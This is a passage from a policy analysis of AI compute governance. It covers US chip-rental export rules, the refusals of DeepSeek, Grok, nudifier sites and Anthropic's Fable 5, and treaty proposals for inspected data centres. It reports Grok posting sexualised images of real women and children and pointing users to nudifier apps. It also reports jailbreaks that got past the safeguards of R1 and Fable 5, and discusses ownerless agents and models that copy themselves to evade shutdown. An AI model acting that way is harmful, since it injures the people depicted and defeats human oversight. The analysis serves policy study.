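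Hosts soon began looking for other customers. The Next Web's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the resale marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason. Data centres in Asia also tried to rent their spare capacity to American buyers.

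The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Next Web's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). It was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. The period they cover includes nearly three weeks before the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

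If it does, refusing Chinese customers cost hosts that found other customers only about 53 cents per chip per hour.

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, Faisal reports. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the day after the announcement that she expected strong results because demand was far greater than supply. Delivery times support her expectation for now. New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so Nvidia should be able to sell to other customers most of what it would have sold for Chinese use.

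The rule has also affected customers with no connection to China. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Malaysia's government told 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the American rule. China, which has no reason to help, has threatened countermeasures.

### One condition in place of hundreds of decisions

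SemiAnalysis counted 209 companies that rent out chips. They decide much less independently when they all need chips from the same supplier and that supplier sets a condition. Even a small neocloud in Jakarta with no interest in American foreign policy has a reason to meet that condition, because it wants next year's chips.

The two network operators that cut off McColo had similar power over one host, but McColo could look for another operator. A neocloud that wants the most advanced AI chips has fewer suppliers to choose from. It cannot avoid the rule by buying from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, because AMD is subject to the same law. This makes the government's rule much stronger than Nvidia's own 50% limit, since a competitor could have sold chips without such a limit.

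The rule still involves more than one decision. Nvidia sells through several distributors and server makers, any of which might overlook a suspicious buyer, and officials have to decide each licence application. A shared rule also fails everywhere at once if the American government changes its mind, as it did in May 2025.

The reports so far describe what sellers and hosts did in the first two weeks, and do not establish that Chinese companies have lost much access. Rentals that began before the rule can continue until February, and the main penalty for continuing without a licence after that is losing future chip supplies. A host that expects a large, profitable Chinese contract to last as long as its existing chips may therefore keep the customer.

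### Chinese chips as a substitute

An upstream supplier has this power only while its customers cannot buy a good enough substitute. The most likely substitute is a Chinese chip, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. A data centre that ran entirely on Ascend chips would not need Nvidia to approve its customers.

In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A host that has given up American chips has much less to lose by ignoring this warning than one that still buys from Nvidia.

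Chinese factories' production capacity limits how far large customers can switch to Chinese chips. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China and restrict its purchases of the fast memory that AI chips need. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Foreign factories must presume that certain powerful chips fall under the controls, and the rule leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that theirs do not.

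The rule also gives Chinese developers who can no longer rent B300s a stronger reason to pay for domestic chips and write software for them. If Jefferies is right, they and their hosts may have tens of billions of dollars a year to spend on products other than Nvidia's. Chinese chip makers would gain from a rival's exit, as the last tax haven does in Elsayyad and Konrad's model, and they could use the money to build more factories.

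A customer who wants to run only a few copies of a model can already do so without Nvidia chips. Running a model depends heavily on having enough memory to hold it, so a larger number of slower chips can also run it, though less efficiently.

### Smuggling and the people who enforce the rule

Chinese buyers also get chips from smugglers. Usually a company in a third country buys the chips, apparently for its own use, and somebody then sends them on to China. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. The Next Web reports that B300 servers were still for sale in Shenzhen's grey market after the rule took effect.

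In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips could run about 600 copies of a model that needs sixteen chips. They would be a small share of the compute available to China's AI industry, which is probably what the officials who wrote the rule care about most.

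The new rule could make smuggling harder or easier. Licences for five countries give officials a chance to examine buyers before the chips leave. But thousands of B300s that lost their intended customers are now being resold, and each resale makes it harder to trace a chip.

The bureau has few people to check compliance. In 2025 it had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, though it may have more now. The bureau expected the January rule on sales to China to add only about 100 licence applications a year. But the November rule covers every shipment of advanced chips to five countries unless the recipient is American-owned, and Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. The bureau's own announcement attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the bureau is also enforcing a rule it did not write.

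Suppliers do some of this screening for the government when they demand customer lists or refuse suspicious buyers. They are likely to be stricter while they can sell every chip they make. A distributor with unsold stock would have less reason to question what a buyer says.

### Many small rentals

If all 209 rental companies provided Chinese customers with the maximum allowed without a licence, 750 H100-equivalents each, the total would be about 157,000, or 1% of the world's AI compute. That is an upper limit, since many of the companies could not spare that many chips. The chips would be of little use for training one large model, because unconnected data centres exchange data too slowly for ordinary training methods, but they could run more than 9,600 separate copies of a finished model.

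The sellers' stricter condition closes much of this gap as long as they keep to it. But it applies only to new chips, so a host can rent out its older ones without asking a distributor.

A threshold of this kind suits the rule's stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training and running advanced AI on a large scale. Lowering it enough to cover a single copy of an AI model would bring thousands of ordinary customers under the licensing system and overwhelm the officials who run it.

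### Checking nationality instead of use

The rule was not designed to stop AI systems from escaping human control. A data centre would have to refuse to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital for analysing scans unless officials granted a licence, but the rule would not affect a Brazilian or French company renting the same number to run unsupervised agents.

Nationality is a practical test because a host can check it from company records without looking at the customer's code. The exemption for recommender systems is the only part of the rule that depends on what the chips are doing, and it is likely to be the hardest to apply. A host normally cannot inspect a customer's model, so it may have to take the customer's word that the chips are recommending videos and not training a chatbot.

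Ownership is not easy to verify either, as Findley and colleagues' tests of company agents showed. A large Chinese developer would struggle to hide behind an untraceable company for long, because few unknown firms rent thousands of chips. An operator who needed only sixteen chips would attract less attention.

The American government could use the same legal method to impose a different condition. For example, it could require every host that buys advanced chips to record who is responsible for each large workload, and to shut down any workload that nobody is responsible for. Hosts would then have a reason to ask about unsupervised agents from any country. The government would also have to decide whether the rule should cover American companies, since the November version exempts many of them and they own most of the chips.

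## AI services refused by governments and by hosting firms

The November rule excludes customers by nationality, regardless of what they run. Since January 2025 governments and companies have also refused particular AI services. Several governments restricted the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, three blocked the chatbot Grok, and prosecutors have pursued websites that make fake nude images. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide. The effect of each refusal depended mostly on who held the model's weights and how much the company behind the service had to lose.

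### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. People could use it through a free app, which sent their questions to servers in China, or download the weights and run the model themselves. The weights take up nearly 700 gigabytes, so sixteen H100 GPUs have enough memory to run a copy.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

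In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February, though people who already had the app could keep using it. The country's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. DeepSeek stopped doing this and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany, again because it sent personal data to China.

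Other governments restricted only official use, so their citizens could still use the app at home. Taiwan, Australia, the Czech Republic and several American states, including Texas and New York, barred it from government devices or networks because they feared that official information would end up in China.

None of these measures applied to the weights. Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January, the day before the Italian order, and Amazon followed on the 30th. An Italian company that rented R1 from either of them sent no data to DeepSeek, so the authority's objection did not apply. Microsoft also treated the app and the model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company did not allow employees to use DeepSeek's app, because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in the answers. Microsoft was renting out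 the same model at the time, and Smith said it had altered its copy to remove harmful side effects.

Refusing a service means rejecting one company's way of running a model, including where it stores data and which safeguards it applies. Refusal of the model itself would require every host to keep the weights off its machines, whoever the customer was. The privacy regulators refused only a service and had no reason to go further, so the American clouds did not undermine them.

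Hosting firms also had possible grounds for refusing the model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A host could have dropped the model or added its own filters in response, but no government required it to do so.

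Kurtzer, whose company sells software for keeping model weights on a customer's own hardware, argues in *This is what happens when you don't control your infrastructure* that no export-control directive can reach them there. The claim is too strong as a matter of law, because American export rules already apply to advanced chips abroad, but it is roughly right that no one can switch off those weights remotely.

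### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some of children.

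X limited access to paying users on 9 January 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia did so on the 11th, and the Philippines followed within the week. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the 14th. That day X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user anywhere. X also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people, but only in places where the images are illegal. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January. All three Asian governments restored access by early February, after the company gave them assurances.

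The product did change everywhere, but it is hard to credit the three blocks with that. X made its first change before any country had blocked Grok. By the time of the second, it also faced British and American investigations, with possible fines under British law of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and daily newspaper coverage. The blocks probably added to the pressure, and the three governments could offer to lift them in exchange for assurances. The second part of the announcement shows that a company can respond to a country's objection by restricting the product there and leaving it unchanged elsewhere.

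*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online abuse, counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Roughly 380,000 date from before February. Users posted about 33,000 more in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying by then. Most of the requests came before 11 January, so requests began to fall before X's main restriction, perhaps because free users had already lost access. Some of the images Grok had made in December were still on X in late March.

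Those counts cover only public posts. After the January changes, Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot directly and found that it still produced sexualised pictures in response to most of their prompts, even when they said the person had not consented. X had been more effective at restricting the public replies that were embarrassing it than at restricting private use of the same tool.

Grok may have directed some of the demand to other services. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes X users asking Grok which app had made an altered picture, or which app was best at making them. Grok named specific services and linked to their websites. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted the tools or were trying to advertise them, and gives no estimate of how many people followed the links.

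### Sites that make fake nude images

The services Grok linked to are known as nudifiers. A customer uploads a photo of a clothed person, nearly always a woman, and pays for a fake nude image or video. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 of these sites for the publication Indicator in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account.

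Amazon responded that it reviews reports of customers breaking its terms and disables prohibited content. Google said it was acting against sites that had violated its rules. Any action they took had little visible effect on the biggest sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that six of ten leading sites it checked that autumn had Google log-in, about the same proportion as before, and five used Cloudflare. The ten had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had more than doubled its traffic.

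The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran a wider search in March 2026 and found 181 sites with about 40 million unique visitors a month. The ten largest had about 54 million visits a month, five times the figure for Indicator's ten. The institute also counted face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lack safeguards, so the difference is not evidence of a fivefold rise.

Cloudflare handled traffic for 104 of the 181 sites, and Vercel served 28 more. The institute says there is no suggestion that such providers know how these sites use them. That may be true of individual sites, but Indicator had publicly named Cloudflare the previous summer.

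If Cloudflare and Vercel both refused all these customers, 49 sites would be unaffected and the other 132 would need a new provider. The institute expects that many would soon find one, because they use standard software that an operator can quickly set up elsewhere. It therefore calls for providers to act together rather than answer takedown requests one by one. Cloudflare and Vercel also mainly deliver web pages. The chips that generate the images can be in another company's data centre, so a nudifier could lose Cloudflare's service and still have its compute.

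Operators have prepared for refusals in other ways:

- Many run several sites at once. Among 28 sites that the institute examined closely, it found at least twelve groups of web addresses with a common operator.
- One of the busiest has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law, with separate companies to collect the money and provide the service.
- Some sites show a familiar card-payment page but settle the payment in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise and drop them.
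- Patane found Facebook advertisements that avoided words such as "undress" and led through harmless-looking addresses to the real site.

Bulletproof hosts sell this kind of evasion to their customers. Nudifier operators seem able to manage much of it with ordinary commercial services.

They have a financial incentive to do so. One service claims to have paid its marketing partners $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40%. Patane could not verify the claim, but if it is true, the partners brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Advertising bans would affect only part of the trade, since more than half the visits to the institute's top ten sites came from people who went there directly.

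### Lawsuits and seizures

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites in August 2024, and the case later grew to cover 22 sites. Some of the companies that register web addresses helped take sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. By June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business.

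Progress then slowed. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that a total of eleven sites had been shut down "at least in California". The qualification matters because a site can satisfy a Californian court by blocking Californian visitors. After eighteen months, Chiu's office had served eight defendants and was still trying to find another.

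Prosecutors have also seized sites that publish or sell finished images. In June, TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department had seized several such sites. In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized the domains of twelve sites under a court order, and said the sites had used the likenesses of about 1,200 people. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that one victim's complaint started the case and that prosecutors had charged nobody. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more sites were operating and said the companies hosting the content were a good place to start.

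A single provider's refusal has already shut down one large site. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sharing fake pornographic videos, closed in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that the site could not continue because of the resulting data loss. Kiwi Farms survived much broader action because its owner had copies of all its data. Journalists were also about to name a man they had linked to MrDeepFakes, which may have made a relaunch less attractive.

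App stores have had more effect than web hosts. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. The clean-up was incomplete. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps in July. Still, an app removed from both stores has few other ways to reach ordinary phone users, while a website dropped by its host can rent from hundreds of others.

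Even without the websites, people could make these images at home. Many nudifiers build on Stable Diffusion or Flux, image models that anyone can download, and researchers have found nearly 35,000 add-ons that let such models depict a particular real person. The institute found that users of the forum 4chan mostly direct one another to this free software rather than to paid sites. Home use takes more skill, so closing the websites would probably stop many casual customers, including schoolchildren, but it would do little to stop people who make images for others on request.

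### The American order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

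The government learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and have it find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that the software vulnerabilities it exposed were minor.

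In this case, Amazon's researchers found the problem, and their report led to the shutdown. Heim and colleagues had worried that cloud providers with a stake in a developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic, would help the developer hide problems from the government.

Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions in the letter, one on emerging technologies essential to national security and one that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The order had to cover use of the running service, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers and a control on them alone would not have affected ordinary users. It is unsettled whether an answer sent to a user abroad counts as an export. An essay on the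 Harvard Law Review blog concludes that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology globally.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had offered the model through their own clouds, had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there.

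R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. This export control worked within hours because a single company subject to American law held the weights. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the strictest authority over that developer can block the model worldwide, even if every other government and cloud provider would allow it. Once the weights are published, the model stays available as long as any one host is willing to run it.

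The order made Fable 5 unavailable but probably did little to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, an attacker refused Fable 5 on 13 June could have done the same work with a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), however, it did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

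### Stopping, moving and changing

| Service | Did it stop? | Did it move? | Did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | New downloads did, in Italy and for ten weeks in South Korea | The model was already available from American clouds | Yes, in how it handled Korean users' data |
| Grok's image editing | Only in three countries, for about three weeks at most | Some users may have turned to nudifiers | Yes, worldwide for public replies on X |
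| Nudifier sites | Some did, a few perhaps only in California | Most could change provider easily | They changed their addresses, payments and advertising, but kept the product |
| Fable 5 | Yes, worldwide for 19 days | No, because Anthropic kept the weights | Yes, with a stricter classifier |

DeepSeek, X and Anthropic all changed something to get back into a market or to avoid losing one. All three were well known and wanted customers in places where a regulator could shut them out. Refusal can work on companies like these even when it covers a small share of the world, because they would rather change the product than lose the business. It worked best when the complaint was specific and easy to fix, such as where prompts were sent or what Grok posted in public.

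Nudifier operators also want revenue, but they have no reputation to protect, and regulators object to the whole product. Only shutting down would satisfy San Francisco, so the operators put their effort into getting around refusals.

An AI agent without an owner would be even harder to influence. A host could close the agent's account, which would stop the copies running there. But regulators would have nobody to negotiate with, and nobody would install a new classifier to get the account back. X gave Indonesia assurances because it wanted Indonesian users, whereas an agent with a willing host in another country could do without Indonesia.

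## Proposals to leave only a few monitored gatekeepers

If hundreds of hosts and dozens of governments can each let an unwanted system run, one remedy is to reduce their number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would put the vast majority of the world's AI chips in data centres under inspection, with the United States and China in charge. The treaty would make it hard for a holdout to train a dangerous new model. It would do much less to control existing models, because anyone could still run one on sixteen H100 chips without telling an inspector.

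### What the treaty would do

Scher and colleagues expect a partial halt to fail because somebody else would carry on. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Each part of the treaty therefore deals with a different party who might carry on:

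1. Developers may not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and they need approval above 10²². This stops a developer who would continue after its rivals had agreed to stop.
2. Governments bring every cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s into a declared data centre. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. No host above that size can then operate unwatched.
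3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Suppliers can then no longer equip a host in secret.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of jobs that the operator has declared. If they cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off. This deals with a declared host that lies about its work.
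5. Governments ban research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train. Such research has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the sixteen-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and a person with a home computer could eventually be a holdout.
6. Governments check on one another with satellites, informants and challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspect site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to twenty of these a year. They are a defence against a government that hides a project of its own.
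7. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and can impose sanctions on anyone who breaks the limits. As a last resort they may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware.

Sixteen H100s are enough to run the largest open models, so the sixteen-chip limit would not prevent people from running them. In the declared data centres, inspectors would look for forbidden training, but customers could still run existing models. Someone could therefore run an unwanted agent on about $500,000 worth of chips without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to eight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for a one-terabyte model unless it is compressed.

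### Finding the chips that people already own

New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them, but governments would also have to find the ones already sold. The table shows how quickly a hidden cluster could reach the 10²⁴ limit and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have found every cluster of that size.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the training limit | Target for finding all such clusters |
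|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, because these sites need large buildings and heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Police would need sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward to find these small clusters. The two-year target conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit.

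Smuggled chips are harder still to find, because they leave few records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If they took a million and the authorities found 99% of them, the remaining 10,000, if connected, could pass the treaty's limit in little more than a day. Those chips would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and other governments might notice in that time.

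### Options that governments could lose for good

Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, uses it in "The Closing Window" as the model of what governments would have to do if they decided to restrain AI. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to do so, and judges four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The four reversible ones are states refusing inspection, states lacking the will to punish violations, AI companies gaining too much political influence, and somebody learning to defeat the monitoring of chips. Those almost impossible to reverse include continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

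Barnett thinks restricting the running of such a model would be much harder than preventing its training, partly because running it takes so few chips. Another reason is that a developer cannot prove that it has deleted a model. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and the developer could have kept any of them. Inspectors would have to monitor running models from then on, even on clusters of just a few chips, either by recognising forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models.

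Barnett doubts that even extreme measures would be enough against a model that could also obtain servers and copy itself. He cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he notes that some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The treaty avoids this problem only if governments adopt it before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously dangerous to run. By 2026 Barnett was warning that companies were racing to automate AI research, and a model that could do such research would be dangerous to run even if it never harmed anyone directly.

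Barnett is less worried about states that refuse to have their chips tracked. He thinks other governments could manage a few of them through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force. But tracking could become infeasible if those states had enough untracked hardware. The danger depends on the absolute amount of that hardware rather than its share of the world's total. In the table above, 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in twelve days, though they make up less than 0.01% of the world's AI compute. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much.

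Pressure might well work on a small state that depends on imports. It is much less convincing against a nuclear power, because attacking its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty's supporters want to prevent.

### Lighter designs

Heim and colleagues would leave the hosts in place and have them follow similar rules in every country. The hosts would check only customers with enough compute for the most advanced models. A customer could try to stay below the compute threshold for these checks by splitting a job among several hosts. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If governments set the threshold just above today's largest models, the customer would need more than ten hosts for a next-generation model, and few hosts have enough spare chips for a share that large.

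Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential, because a strict country acting alone would drive risky customers elsewhere. It would also face privacy disputes like those between the United States and Europe, where the EU's top court has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to America. They suggest that an American host could report a French customer to the French government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

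One option for winning over reluctant countries is a club whose members sell advanced chips only to countries with adequate oversight. The November rule on Chinese customers uses the same leverage, but the club would set a condition that any country could meet. It would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chip-making, and it could damage the American chip industry.

This plan would reduce the number of separate decisions but not the number of hosts, and each host would still have to apply the rules honestly. To address that, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chips report their use directly to an international agency as well as to whoever is responsible for them, so a host could not hide a customer just by leaving it out of its records. Neither design would catch someone who runs a single copy of a model on sixteen chips.

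Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a stricter regime, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". It includes a global register of AI chips, production quotas and offline licensing. Each chip would be licensed for a set number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down until an authority issued a new licence. A host that suppliers had cut off could not keep using its existing chips for years, because they would become useless soon after the authority refused to renew their licences.

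Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add a basic version through a software update within about a year. But a well-resourced attacker might defeat it, and owners can decline updates, as Scher and colleagues point out. A tamper-proof version would take several years of research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inspections of data centres as ready to use, but puts location tracking built into chips in its lowest category, for tools without a working prototype. So for now, a strict regime would depend on governments admitting inspectors.

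### Governments that keep inspectors out

Military sites are the most obvious difficulty. Barnett thinks states may refuse to open them, and outsiders can't tell an honest state that refuses from one with something to hide. He takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get the two powers to sign, but it reduces direct scrutiny of the organisations best able to hide a project.

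A bigger gap is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection unanimously. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and threats.

Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. both use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It has 191 members, and its inspectors have exposed undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and acquired them too. The treaty probably kept some other states from acquiring them. Scher et al. don't consider that good enough for AI, because they compare one superintelligence built by a holdout to an all-out nuclear war.

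Inspection also exposes secrets. A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show all its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors, who would both have to approve the work on site. The treaty forbids them to take data away, but they could still remember a useful method. Heim and colleagues warn that even under their lighter scheme, governments would be strongly tempted to misuse their access. They note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to open at least 42,000 accounts.

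### Too much power for a few gatekeepers

Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan, acknowledging that a government could use centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. Barnett and colleagues also concede that such measures would greatly expand international government authority. The draft treaty's rules on voting and withdrawal would give two governments a lot of power. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members and would settle disputes. A country that objected could leave, but it would have to give up its large clusters.

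These powers could block useful work. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a medium-sized model for weather forecasting. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse, perhaps to protect a company at home or to punish Brazil in an unrelated dispute. The treaty allows exemptions for safe uses, but either government could veto those as well. At present, a university that one host turns away can try another. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a lone dissenter is sometimes right, and this matters more when the dissenter has no other host to try.

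Inspectors would also approve only methods on an official list. Boudry argued that many independent breeders make AI systems less likely to all turn out alike, and a single list would remove some of that variety.

A small group of gatekeepers can also permit what it should refuse. If Washington and Beijing agreed to raise the training limit for a joint military project, no other gatekeeper could stop them. Each could also block punishment of itself or an ally, because the council must agree unanimously to act against a violator.

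Heim and colleagues worry that compliance costs could concentrate power in the hyperscalers. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and steering those buyers to large cloud providers, since a few big sites are easier to track. Those providers would then decide who gets compute, and some have a financial stake in the developers they would be checking.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The treaty would also bind the two governments, so unless they agreed to change the rules, they could not build such a system while forbidding it to others. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrowly defined powers and more openness.

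This is a strong reply for anyone who shares their forecast. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that no small group could control it, would see mostly drawbacks in the treaty. They also compare the treaty with no restraint at all, but a scheme like Heim and colleagues' would give the two governments much less power than the treaty would.

Adding more countries to the council would spread that power, and the treaty allows it. But as long as the council must decide unanimously, each new member could also block an inspection or a stricter limit, so the member least willing to act would determine how firmly the others could enforce the treaty.
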